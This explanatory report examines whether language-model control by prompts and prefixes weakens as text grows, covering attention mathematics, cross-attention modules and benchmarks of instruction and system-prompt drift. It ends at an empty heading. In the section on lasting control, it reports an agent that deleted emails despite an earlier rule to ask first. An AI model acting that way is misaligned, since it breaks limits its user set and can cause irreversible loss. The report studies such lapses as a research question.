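# Why prompt-based control of language models weakens with distance, and whether cross-attention control modules avoid the problem

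## How do prompts, prefixes and cross-attention modules steer a language model?

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text with chosen properties, such as a favourable tone, a given topic or a list of required words. The most common method is to put an instruction before the text. This can be a user's request to a chatbot or a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company behind the chatbot places at the start of each conversation and the user usually does not see. The instruction stays in place as the text grows, so each new word is farther from it. *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues that control tends to weaken with this distance. It proposes a small add-on network that uses a mechanism called cross-attention to draw on the instruction again for every word the model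 produces.

In this report, the control signal is the words or trained numbers that specify what the model's output should be like. The base model is the pretrained language model that the signal steers.

### Attention in a decoder-only model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Most chatbots use decoder-only models, in which the instruction and the generated text form a single sequence that passes through a single stack of layers.

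*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer design that the layers follow. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A layer of a decoder-only model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network transforms each position's hidden state separately.

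For attention, the layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token with the key of each token it may read, number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is a logit, a raw score. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares:

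$$\text{Attn}(q) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\; v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Suppose the text is "The soup was", and the newest token, "was", has the query (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "The", (1, 0, 0, 1) for "soup" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "was". The dot products of the query with these keys are 0, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √4 gives logits of 0, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 1, which total 4.72, so the shares are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The output therefore consists mostly of the value of "soup", which helps the model predict an adjective for it. A real model repeats this calculation many times. The original transformer had eight attention heads in each attention layer, each with its own queries, keys, values and softmax.

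Attention in a decoder-only model is causal, meaning each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the logits of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into attention weights of zero. The keys and values of an instruction at the start of the sequence are therefore fixed once computed and cannot adapt to the text that follows.

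### Hard and soft prefixes

A hard prefix is a control signal written in ordinary words and placed before the text, such as "A positive text:" (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *LaPA²*). A soft prefix consists of trained vectors that don't correspond to words. Li and Liang (2021) developed the best-known kind in *Prefix-Tuning*, partly because written instructions had failed with GPT-2 and BART. They froze the base model, put a few vectors (ten by default) in front of the input at every layer, and trained only those vectors until the model could do a task, such as turning a table entry about a coffee shop into a sentence. Later tokens attend to the vectors as if they were "virtual tokens". On table-to-text tasks, the method performed nearly as well as retraining all of GPT-2, with about 0.1% as many trained parameters. Prompt tuning, a lighter variant, trains vectors only at the input layer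 and lets the model compute the activations at later layers.

Hard and soft prefixes look very different to a user, but both affect later tokens only through attention. The model's weights are fixed, and its feed-forward networks process each position separately. A later token can attend to the prefix's keys and values directly, or to another token that has already done so. The prefix also influences which words the model generates, and those words stay in the text, but they too affect later tokens only through attention.

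*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that in a causal decoder, any prompt that comes first can be replaced by a fixed list of keys and values at each layer without changing the outputs at later positions, provided those positions keep their original numbering. In a small three-layer test model, the two versions agreed to within rounding error. A hard prefix is thus a special case of a soft prefix that spans every layer, in which the vectors come from real words.

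Some more elaborate methods run the base model with and without the prefix and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. Others run it under opposing prefixes and use the results as a classifier to reweight the candidates for the next word. Yang and colleagues point out that all of these methods still need the prefix to affect the model's internal computation, which it can do only through attention.

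### Encoders and cross-attention

The original transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues built for translation, has both an encoder stack and a decoder stack. The encoder processes the source sentence, and every source token can attend to every other. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer has a cross-attention step between its self-attention and its feed-forward network. In this step, the queries come from the translation generated so far, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. The encoder runs once, and the decoder attends to its output at every layer for every new token.

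If an encoder-decoder model were used for control, the encoder would process the instruction "positive review" and the decoder would generate the text "The soup was". The instruction would then be in its own sequence rather than in front of the text.

The two architectures differ less than this suggests. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) rewrites an ordinary decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder with extra restrictions, without changing its behaviour. One difference is how they process the input. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from two related Google models. In the decoder-only Gemma 3, image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after the image, while in the encoder of T5Gemma 2 they can. How well a control signal persists depends more directly on which tokens share a softmax.

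### Joint and separate softmax

Suppose the hard prefix "positive review" comes before "The soup was", and the newest token's attention logits are 1 for "positive" and 0 for "review". A joint softmax normalises all five tokens together, so any share one token gains comes from the others. The text then grows to "The soup was hot and the". To isolate the effect of the added tokens, the old logits stay the same and each new word has a logit of 0.

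One softmax normalises the attention scores for the two instruction tokens, as is usual in cross-attention to an encoded instruction. A separate softmax normalises the scores for the text in the self-attention step.

| Token | Logit | Joint, 3 words of text | Joint, 6 words of text | Separate, 3 words of text | Separate, 6 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
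| review | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| The | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| soup | 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| was | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| hot, and, the (each) | 0 | – | 0.09 | – | 0.13 |
| Instruction in total | | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding three unremarkable words to the text reduces the attention on the instruction by a quarter under the joint softmax, a loss called attention dilution, but does not reduce it under the separate softmax. If one number in the value vectors is 1 for both instruction tokens and 0 for every word of the text, the joint output on that number falls from 0.44 to 0.33 when the three words are added, while the output of the separate control branch stays at 1.

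He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived the general rule for the joint case:

$$\text{output} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Attn}(\text{text}) + \lambda\,\text{Attn}(\text{prefix}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_{\text{prefix}}}{Z_{\text{prefix}} + Z_{\text{text}}}$$

*Z* is the sum of the exponentials over a given set of tokens. In the example, *Z* is 3.72 for the prefix and 4.72 for the three words of text, so λ is 0.44. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) writes the same relationship as a fraction whose denominator includes both the prefix and the text. Within one layer, a prefix adds its own contribution to the output and scales down the contribution of every text token by the same factor, so it cannot make that layer attend to "soup" rather than "was". It can do so in higher layers, because the blended output changes their queries and keys.

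A separate softmax guarantees only that the attention shares of the control tokens sum to one. The split between "positive" and "review" can still shift, because the query changes with each new word. The softmax also doesn't determine how much the control branch counts once the model adds it to everything else. For example, LLaMA-Adapter, a method that Li and colleagues analyse in the *Atlas*, multiplies the output of a separately normalised prompt by a learned gate that starts at zero, so the prompt initially has no effect even though its attention shares still sum to one.

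Normalising attention to the instruction separately from attention to the text also has a drawback. In *Dual-Stream Simultaneous Translation via 2D Grid Attention*, Pu and Zhang (2026) needed to merge attention to a source text with attention to its translation. They rejected adding two separately normalised outputs because the sum weights both equally, whatever the underlying scores, so the model cannot learn which stream is more informative at a given moment. The same applies to control. A word like "and" needs little guidance from the instruction "positive review", and a joint softmax lets the layer give more weight to other tokens. Separate normalisation protects the instruction from competition, but it also keeps the instruction active when it isn't useful, unless training teaches the model to shrink its contribution by some other means.

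A model can have an encoder without giving cross-attention its own softmax. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) merges self-attention and cross-attention into one module, in which encoder and decoder tokens share one softmax. In a test on an earlier model, this saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered average benchmark performance by about 0.3 points. LLaMA-Adapter, by contrast, has a separate softmax but no encoder. Whether cross-attention protects a control signal from competition therefore depends on how the model normalises attention.

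### Where lasting control matters

Many uses of language models depend on a condition that is stated once and meant to hold for a long time, such as a character's age in the first chapter of a novel or a persona that a company gives its chatbot before the conversation starts. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and found that the number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with length, which is compatible with a constant rate per page. *ConWriter* (2026), which counts errors relative to length, likewise treats length as a general risk factor rather than a steady cause of decline. For agents, which are models that act through software tools, a lapse can be irreversible. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to ask before deleting any email and, many harmless turns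 later, asks it to resume cleaning the inbox without repeating the rule. In such tests, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the earlier rule in 12.4% of cases. The rate was 1.0% when the user restated the rule, and also 1.0% when the user did not restate it but the history was short. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the general problem constraint drift in systems of several agents. These findings concern behaviour, and a rule can fail for reasons unrelated to the share of attention it receives.

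### Three meanings of distance

"Distance from the prompt" can refer to three different quantities. One is the number of competing tokens, as in the table above.

Another is the positional gap. Attention alone does not depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added sines and cosines that encode position to each token's vector, and many later models make the logit depend on the offset between query and key. A model may therefore treat an instruction 2,000 positions back differently from one 20 positions back, even when it can attend to the same number of tokens. Position numbers alone can change the output. When Li and colleagues replaced a prompt with its equivalent keys and values but did not preserve the numbering, the two versions of their test model gave different outputs.

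As the distance from the prompt grows, the model can also have more of its own text to imitate. Three hundred words of a lukewarm review make further lukewarm words likely, whatever the instruction asked for. Imitation can also reinforce the instruction, since a review that began warmly carries the effect of "positive review" in its own wording. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, distinguishes between traces of the prompt that can survive in the generated text and those that can survive in the model's hidden state. To study the hidden state alone, Xiang places the same human-written passage after two different prompts.

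In ordinary generation, each new token increases the number of tokens competing with the instruction for attention, the distance back to the instruction, and the amount of the model's own text in the context. An experimenter can vary them separately. Inserting text before the instruction adds competing tokens without increasing the distance, although the instruction's tokens will then attend to that text too. Skipping position numbers after the instruction increases the distance without adding competing tokens. Replacing the model's text with a human-written passage of equal length removes the model's own text without changing the other two quantities.

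## Does control weaken as the generated text grows?

Papers on control modules tend to treat the fading of prompts as an established fact. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Residual Memory Transformer, write that previous studies "have revealed" it and cite two, but these citations rest largely on one paper, *Controllable Generation from Pre-trained Language Models via Inverse Prompting* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2021). The other, *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting* (Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues, 2022), cites Zou and colleagues when it calls a prompt's influence "negatively correlated" with its distance from the next token. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2022) also presents the effect as a known problem that Zou and colleagues set out to solve.

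### The original claim

Zou and colleagues built a Chinese language model with 2.86 billion parameters and had it answer questions from Zhihu, a website similar to Quora. They describe a "run-away" problem in which the text gradually becomes irrelevant to the question, and they blame the growing distance from the prompt. Their evidence is sample answers and human ratings of whole answers. Thirty people rated the answers to 100 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average relevance score was 3.21 for ordinary prompting and 3.67 for answers written by people. The researchers did not measure relevance at different positions in an answer or compare short answers with long ones.

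Inverse prompting, one proposed remedy, generates several candidates for each short stretch of text and favours those from which the model could most easily work out the original question. This raised relevance to 3.59, so ordinary prompting left room for improvement. But the gain could have come from any part of the answer, including the beginning.

In some of the paper's examples, the prompt failed from the start, before the text had time to drift. When asked how to wash purple sweet potato out of clothes, the ordinary model began with advice about milk stains. Given the title "Arctic Cat", GPT-2 wrote a page of horoscopes that opened with Virgo.

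Carlsson and colleagues compared word inclusion with and without a preceding passage, but two conditions cannot show how control changes as a text grows.

### Accuracy from 64 to 512 tokens

Yang and colleagues measured the effect directly in *LaPA²*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They compared outputs of 64, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, the longest of which is roughly 380 English words. For sentiment and topic, they used GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, and three prefix methods:

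- The simplest puts a prefix before the text and samples from the model as usual.
- Contrastive Prefixes sets prefixes for opposing attributes against each other.
- Air-Decoding uses opposing prefixes to reweight the candidates for the next word.

The sentiment prefixes were ordinary words, such as "Very positive:", and the topic prefixes were 20 trained vectors. For sentiment, the models continued 15 short openings, producing 100 texts for each. For topic, they continued 20 openings. Separate RoBERTa classifiers then labelled the finished texts. The sentiment classifier, trained on Yelp reviews, was 98.53% accurate on test examples from that dataset. The topic classifier, trained on the AG News collection of news items, was 95.57% accurate on test examples from AG News.

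The table below gives the percentage of texts with the requested attribute. It includes FreeCtrl, a prefix-free method that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Method | Sentiment, 64 tokens | Sentiment, 512 tokens | Topic, 64 tokens | Topic, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Decoding | 96.07 | 89.07 | 96.23 | 81.18 |
| Contrastive Prefixes | 83.73 | 79.07 | 88.68 | 69.15 |
| Prefix alone | 67.53 | 64.60 | 70.83 | 70.33 |
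| FreeCtrl (no prefix) | 94.80 | 98.47 | 74.43 | 62.95 |

Air-Decoding lost 7 points on sentiment and 15 on topic. These figures probably understate the problem, because a strongly positive opening can cause the whole text to be classified as positive. Yang and colleagues therefore split Air-Decoding's outputs in two and classified each half separately. At 512 tokens, 92.47% of first halves had the right sentiment, compared with 74.93% of second halves. For topic, the figures were 88.23% and 74.90%.

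Random variation is probably too small to explain this gap. Air-Decoding writes the first 256 tokens of a long text in the same way as a complete 256-token text, so the two should score alike, and their scores are within two points of each other. Starting in the middle of a story could make a second half harder to classify, but this can't explain most of the drop at 512 tokens, because the second halves of 256-token texts also start mid-story and 91.83% of them still had the right sentiment.

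The results for the prefix alone are less clear. Yang and colleagues report a decline for all three methods, but with the prefix alone, topic accuracy fell by only half a point overall and stayed within two points of its starting value at every length. Sentiment accuracy rose to 70.93% at 128 tokens before it fell. If losing attention to the prefix were enough to weaken control, control should also weaken in the method that relies on the prefix most directly.

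Repetition may hide some of the loss of control. In the 512-token topic texts, 56% of three-token sequences were distinct, compared with 72% for Contrastive Prefixes. A model that repeats phrases about football stays on the topic of sport even if the prefix no longer influences it.

### Declines that prefix attention cannot explain

FreeCtrl steers the model without a prefix, by adjusting activations in its feed-forward networks. In longer texts, its topic accuracy still fell by 11.5 points, while its sentiment accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Topic accuracy can therefore fall in longer texts for reasons other than fading attention to a prefix.

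Some of the decline may come from the classifier. AG News items are typically a headline and a sentence or two, so a classifier trained on them may be less reliable on 512 tokens of prose. The text may also drift off topic. A story that opens with a football match can move on to the players' families, and the model then continues from its own recent text. Both would affect prefix methods too. Scores for uncontrolled or human-written texts of the same lengths would help show how much of the decline they account for, but the comparison does not include any.

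Air-Decoding may also have a length problem of its own. As Yang and colleagues write its formula, the probability of the next word $x_t$ for a desired attribute $a$ is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The last factor is the base model's ordinary prediction. The factor before it is the estimated probability that the whole text so far, including the candidate word, has the attribute. The exponent $\omega$ sets the strength of control and is 140 for sentiment.

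Suppose a candidate word is twice as likely under the negative prefix as under the positive one. Early in the text, the odds that the text is positive might be 3 to 1. The word would halve them to 1.5 to 1, lowering the probability from 0.75 to 0.60. Raising the ratio of these probabilities to the power of 140 nearly rules the word out. Later, the odds might be 1,000 to 1. The same word would halve them to 500 to 1, but the probability would barely change, and the word would lose only about 13% of its weight.

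A text that is already clearly positive could therefore turn negative for some time before the method counteracted the change. This would fit the high scores for whole texts and the low scores for second halves. It is an inference from the formula, however, and Air-Decoding also adjusts the distributions used in the formula, which may reduce the effect. It also cannot explain the results for Contrastive Prefixes, which does not use this kind of reweighting but lost more topic accuracy than Air-Decoding.

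### Toxicity in larger models

Yang and colleagues also tested whether larger models could avoid toxic language. The models continued 203 openings that tend to provoke it, 20 times each, and Perspective API, an automated scoring service, rated the results. The NegPrompt method puts "Very nontoxic:" before the text. PREADD describes toxic text in a prefix and pushes the model's predictions away from it. Palette combines predictions made under different prompts. DATG steers word choice with graphs of attribute-related words instead of a prefix.

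The table shows average toxicity at 64 and 512 tokens. Lower is better.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 39.3 → 37.6 | 38.2 → 36.5 | 44.1 → 42.9 |
| PREADD | 29.7 → 28.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 | 36.2 → 36.6 |
| Palette | 42.9 → 41.2 | 43.3 → 41.8 | 22.0 → 43.1 |
| DATG (no prefix) | 33.3 → 33.8 | 36.0 → 35.1 | 20.0 → 42.9 |

In ten of the twelve cases, toxicity changed by less than two points, usually downward. NegPrompt is the most informative case because it depends on its prefix alone. On LLaMA-2 7B, attention to the prefix fell steadily over 512 tokens, but toxicity did not rise.

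This does not prove that the prefix kept its full influence. The provocative opening also sits at the start of the text, so its influence may fade too. If the opening's pull towards toxic language and the prefix's pull away from it weakened together, the average could stay level. The study also gives no scores for uncontrolled models, so it is hard to tell how much NegPrompt reduced toxicity. It had at least some effect, since raising attention to the prefix lowered toxicity by about two to four points.

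Both large increases occurred on Pythia 12B, one with a prefix method and one without. Both methods produced very repetitive text on that model. At 512 tokens, only 4% of three-token sequences in DATG's texts were distinct, compared with 62% on LLaMA-2 7B. For Palette, the figures were 12% and 49%. NegPrompt's texts on Pythia were far more varied, at 63%, and their toxicity stayed level. The increases may therefore be due more to the text breaking down into repetition than to distance from an instruction.

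The clearest evidence of fading comes from one small model and two attributes. Yang and colleagues did not test sentiment or topic on the larger models, and they did not test any chat models or texts longer than 512 tokens.

### Instructions in outputs of thousands of words

Other researchers have benchmarked instruction-tuned models on writing much longer texts, and the models often missed requirements that applied late in a long answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

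LongGenBench tests models on writing long texts with many similar parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year. Some requirements apply to particular parts, such as mentioning the wife's birthday in the entry for 29 June. Kutomanov (2026) reports in the review *Instruction Capacity* that compliance dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens and continued to fall towards 16,000. In the 16,000-token version, Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the requested parts but met 24.0% of these requirements, so missing parts explain little of the failure. Kutomanov notes that the benchmark shows the decline only as a smoothed curve, with no measure of uncertainty. About 45% of the long answers also degenerated into repetition.

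*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VOLTBench, a benchmark in which models write documents of 5 to 500 sections. Certain sections must start with a given letter, contain a given keyword and follow a given theme. Most models handled up to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had such constraints, and no model got more than 40 of those sections right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

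These numbers don't separate constraints that the models forgot from text that they never wrote. In a simpler task that asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini stopped after an average of 7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 2. A model that stops after two sections has not followed its instructions, but their distance is not the reason. When He and colleagues blocked the end-of-text token until the final section and nudged the model towards each new heading, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words instead of 445. This correction changes the output probabilities and does not strengthen attention to the prompt.

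He and colleagues also tracked how much attention two smaller models paid to the constraints while writing a 40-part diary. Attention spiked at the start of each new entry rather than declining smoothly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the spikes stopped after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. Qwen2.5-7B showed an unusually large spike at around token 750, just before it skipped ahead to the last entry, so too little attention to the prompt cannot fully explain that failure. They treat the attention measurements as correlational evidence and mention other possible causes, including a shortage of long outputs in the training data.

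### Accumulated errors and fading control

A longer answer is more likely to contain a mistake, even if the model's control over each entry does not weaken. If a model gets each entry right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of completing 10 entries without error and a 37% chance of completing 100.

*LongProc* (2025) used accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict accuracy on longer outputs, assuming a constant error rate per entry. Actual accuracy was generally lower than predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two tasks, so errors per entry do seem to become more common in longer outputs. But the tasks are step-by-step procedures in which one mistake can spoil later steps, so a rising error rate does not necessarily mean that the model has lost track of its instructions.

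The apparent steepness of the decline also depends on what the benchmark measures. In *LongWeave* (2025), DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini scored nearly 60% on outputs of 1,000 tokens and about 40% on outputs of 8,000. *LIFEBench* (2025) rated general writing quality at different required lengths. In the most common pattern, which DeepSeek-R1 followed, quality peaked at 512 or 1,024 words and then typically fell by less than one point. Long text can evidently remain readable while missing specific requirements.

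The type of instruction also matters. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a writing task with a formatting rule, then added a second task to the same prompt. When the second task was an arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for the other two, but the models still obeyed bans on certain words almost perfectly. Mittal explains that the model has a chance to obey a ban with every new word, while it must produce a closing phrase hundreds of tokens later. The pattern can reverse in conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that prohibitions weakened over successive turns while requirements to include something held.

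Mittal's result may have causes other than distance. If a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a given phrase and then adds an arithmetic problem, a model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and solve the problem afterwards, which would count as a failure. The test also used only six prompts for each type of rule. In another version, compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal labelled the rule as important and added a reminder at the end of the prompt. But that version also dropped the original writing task, keeping only the rule and the second task, so the gain may be due as much to the simpler request as to the reminder.

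Kutomanov designed a test that avoids several of these difficulties. The prompt contains a meaningless string of words and a list of rules that each replace one word with another. Every replacement is either right or wrong, has a known position in the answer and does not affect the others. Kutomanov used 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini to estimate the separate effects of the number of rules, the length of the text and the position of the word. Accuracy fell as each increased. With everything else at its easiest setting, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy dropped below 95%. Because the words form no story, a change of subject cannot explain why later replacements were less accurate.

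## Do chat models drift from their system prompts?

Researchers use the term "instruction drift" for a chat model's gradual departure from its system prompt. The text between the system prompt and the model's next reply includes the user's messages, which compete with the prompt and may have nothing to do with it.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts. The chatbot under test might be told "Always reply in French", while the copy playing the user was told to be very happy. Each conversation lasted eight rounds, with one message from each side per round.

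The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the chatbot answer again. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French. The test questions were never added to the conversation, so a test in round 3 could not influence round 4. The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to memorise.

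Across 200 random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less closely as conversations went on. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-16k followed its prompt better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Some test questions encouraged answers that would break the chatbot's rule. For example, a chatbot told to be cheerful was asked about its most disappointing experience. The scores therefore measure how well a model follows its prompt under mild pressure.

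LLaMA2-chat-70B also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had not been given. It could only have picked up that behaviour from the partner's messages, so it was probably imitating them. Li and colleagues tested whether this explained the drift by giving the partner an empty system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instructions were not the cause.

### Attention within and between turns

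Li and colleagues suspected that the chatbot was attending less to its prompt. They tracked the share of attention that LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, gave to the system prompt as it wrote its replies. The share stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply between replies.

Length alone would produce a different pattern. Suppose the system prompt has 50 tokens, each user message has 50 and each reply has 200. If the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the system prompt's share would fall from 50% to 17% during the first reply, then only to 14% by the start of the second, because the user's message adds few tokens. Most of the early loss would occur within replies, where Li and colleagues saw almost none. During the eighth reply, the share would fall only from 2.7% to 2.4%, so nearly flat attention within a reply is less surprising late in a conversation than at the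 start.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to who wrote the text. In their simplified mathematical model, the hidden states for the chatbot's own words stay close to those for the prompt, while those for a user's words can point in new directions and draw attention away from the prompt.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, coming from 12 conversations and one of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA2-7B. For a single long text, Li and colleagues' account predicts a plateau, but Yang and colleagues saw a steady fall in LLaMA2-7B. The drift scores also come from different models than the attention measurements, and Li and colleagues describe the link between lost attention and drift as co-occurrence. They then tested a correction called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention, but a more direct experiment is needed to show that lost attention causes drift.

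A later study offers little support for attention as a warning sign. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, studied nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. "Cognitive fatigue" is their analogy for the way text deteriorates as a model writes. They combined three signals into a single index:

- the share of attention on the prompt in the model's last layer
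- the distance between the current hidden state and the hidden state at the end of the prompt
- the entropy of the next-word prediction, which is low when the model is very sure of the next word and high when it is unsure.

Attention to the prompt was near zero throughout with an input of 1,446 tokens, and much higher with one of 192 tokens. But low attention did not identify the texts that went wrong. On a set of reasoning questions, entropy alone picked out the most repetitive quarter of the outputs with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hidden-state distance scored 0.93 and attention scored 0.31. A score below 0.5 means that the most repetitive texts tended to keep more attention on the prompt than the others did.

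This result is about repetition in answers of at most 120 tokens. Repetition does not reliably show whether a model is following its instructions, because a model can repeat itself while obeying them or break them without repeating itself. Marwah and colleagues say that they have not validated the index as a measure of instruction drift and did not study dialogue.

### Longer conversations

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on conversations of different lengths and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 0 to 10. The average score was 8.54 for two-turn conversations, 7.77 for those of 5 to 12 turns and 6.32 for those averaging more than 60 turns. Each length came from a different benchmark with different questions, so length may not explain the whole decline.

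Hong and colleagues also measured adherence to standing instructions. In one example, a user asks the model to begin every reply with the letter "o". The first reply starts with "ok", but the second starts with "Sports". On a task of this kind, Mistral scored 5.76, and their system, Rhea, raised the score to 8.18. Rhea stores standing instructions separately and puts them at the start of the context in every turn. It also compresses the model's earlier replies or omits them when they seem irrelevant.

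Compressing the replies without storing the instructions separately raised the score to 7.37, about two-thirds of the full gain. Attention dilution could explain this, but so could imitation, because the model no longer had the full text of earlier replies that broke the rule. The model may also have improved because Hong and colleagues trained it further on conversations.

The longest controlled test is in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which a simulated user asks everyday questions and sets constraints taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". Another model, GPT-oss-120B, judged whether each reply met the constraints. It was right 93.6% of the time when checked on answers with known results.

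The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns. The averages cover 11 models, and the last column shows the best model.

| Constraints | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, set in the first turn | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, set in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

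The 63% overstates the drift. A reply counts as correct only if it meets every active constraint, so a model with one constraint in turn 1 and three in turn 50 faces a harder test at the end. Some models may also have lost the constraint, because Canaverde and colleagues cut off the oldest text, which could include the first turn, when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. This truncation cannot explain the 27% fall in the last row, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

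In another version of the test, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even after 40 turns. This suggests that the number of competing tokens isn't the only factor, since a constraint introduced at turn 41 would otherwise start out much weaker than one introduced at turn 1. The new constraint's closeness to the reply seems to compensate for the extra tokens, or perhaps the models give special weight to the user's latest message. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn. The context still contained old constraints and replies that followed them, which may have drawn the model back to its earlier behavior.

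These constraints came from the user, so the results may not fully apply to system prompts, which developers often train models to treat differently.

### Failures without much distance

Some well-known failures in conversation begin too early for distance to be the main cause. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One maths problem about snowballs became five messages: the question, the reason for making snowballs, the rate of production, the target and the rate of melting.

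When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their average performance was 39% lower than when they received it all at once. This result covers more than 200,000 conversations across six tasks and 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3. Putting all the pieces into one message gave 95% of the full-instruction performance, so splitting up the wording explains little of the drop. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

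In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers split the same instructions into two to eight pieces. Performance dropped with two pieces and changed little with more. Laban and colleagues found that the models often answered before they had all the information, guessed the missing details and then relied on their wrong answers. Distance from the earlier pieces can explain only a small part of the loss, because repeating all of them in every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 65.3, far below the 93.0 it achieved with the full instruction.

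Two later studies suggest that the models have the necessary ability but do not use it well in conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to information spread over a conversation as they would if it came in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The architecture stayed the same, so the original shortfall was largely due to training.

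Models sometimes have trouble dropping an old instruction. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models in conversations where users reveal new details, revise earlier ones or switch to a different request. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with receiving the complete request at once, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had more trouble as the changes became more complex. A mechanism that kept the first instruction's influence from weakening could make these failures worse.

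System prompts can also fail when they conflict with what the user says. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, distinguish between models that overlook a relevant rule and models that handle such a conflict badly. A conflict can occur as early as the first message. Training on realistic examples improved performance considerably but did not make it reliable.

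### Models that can repeat the rule they break

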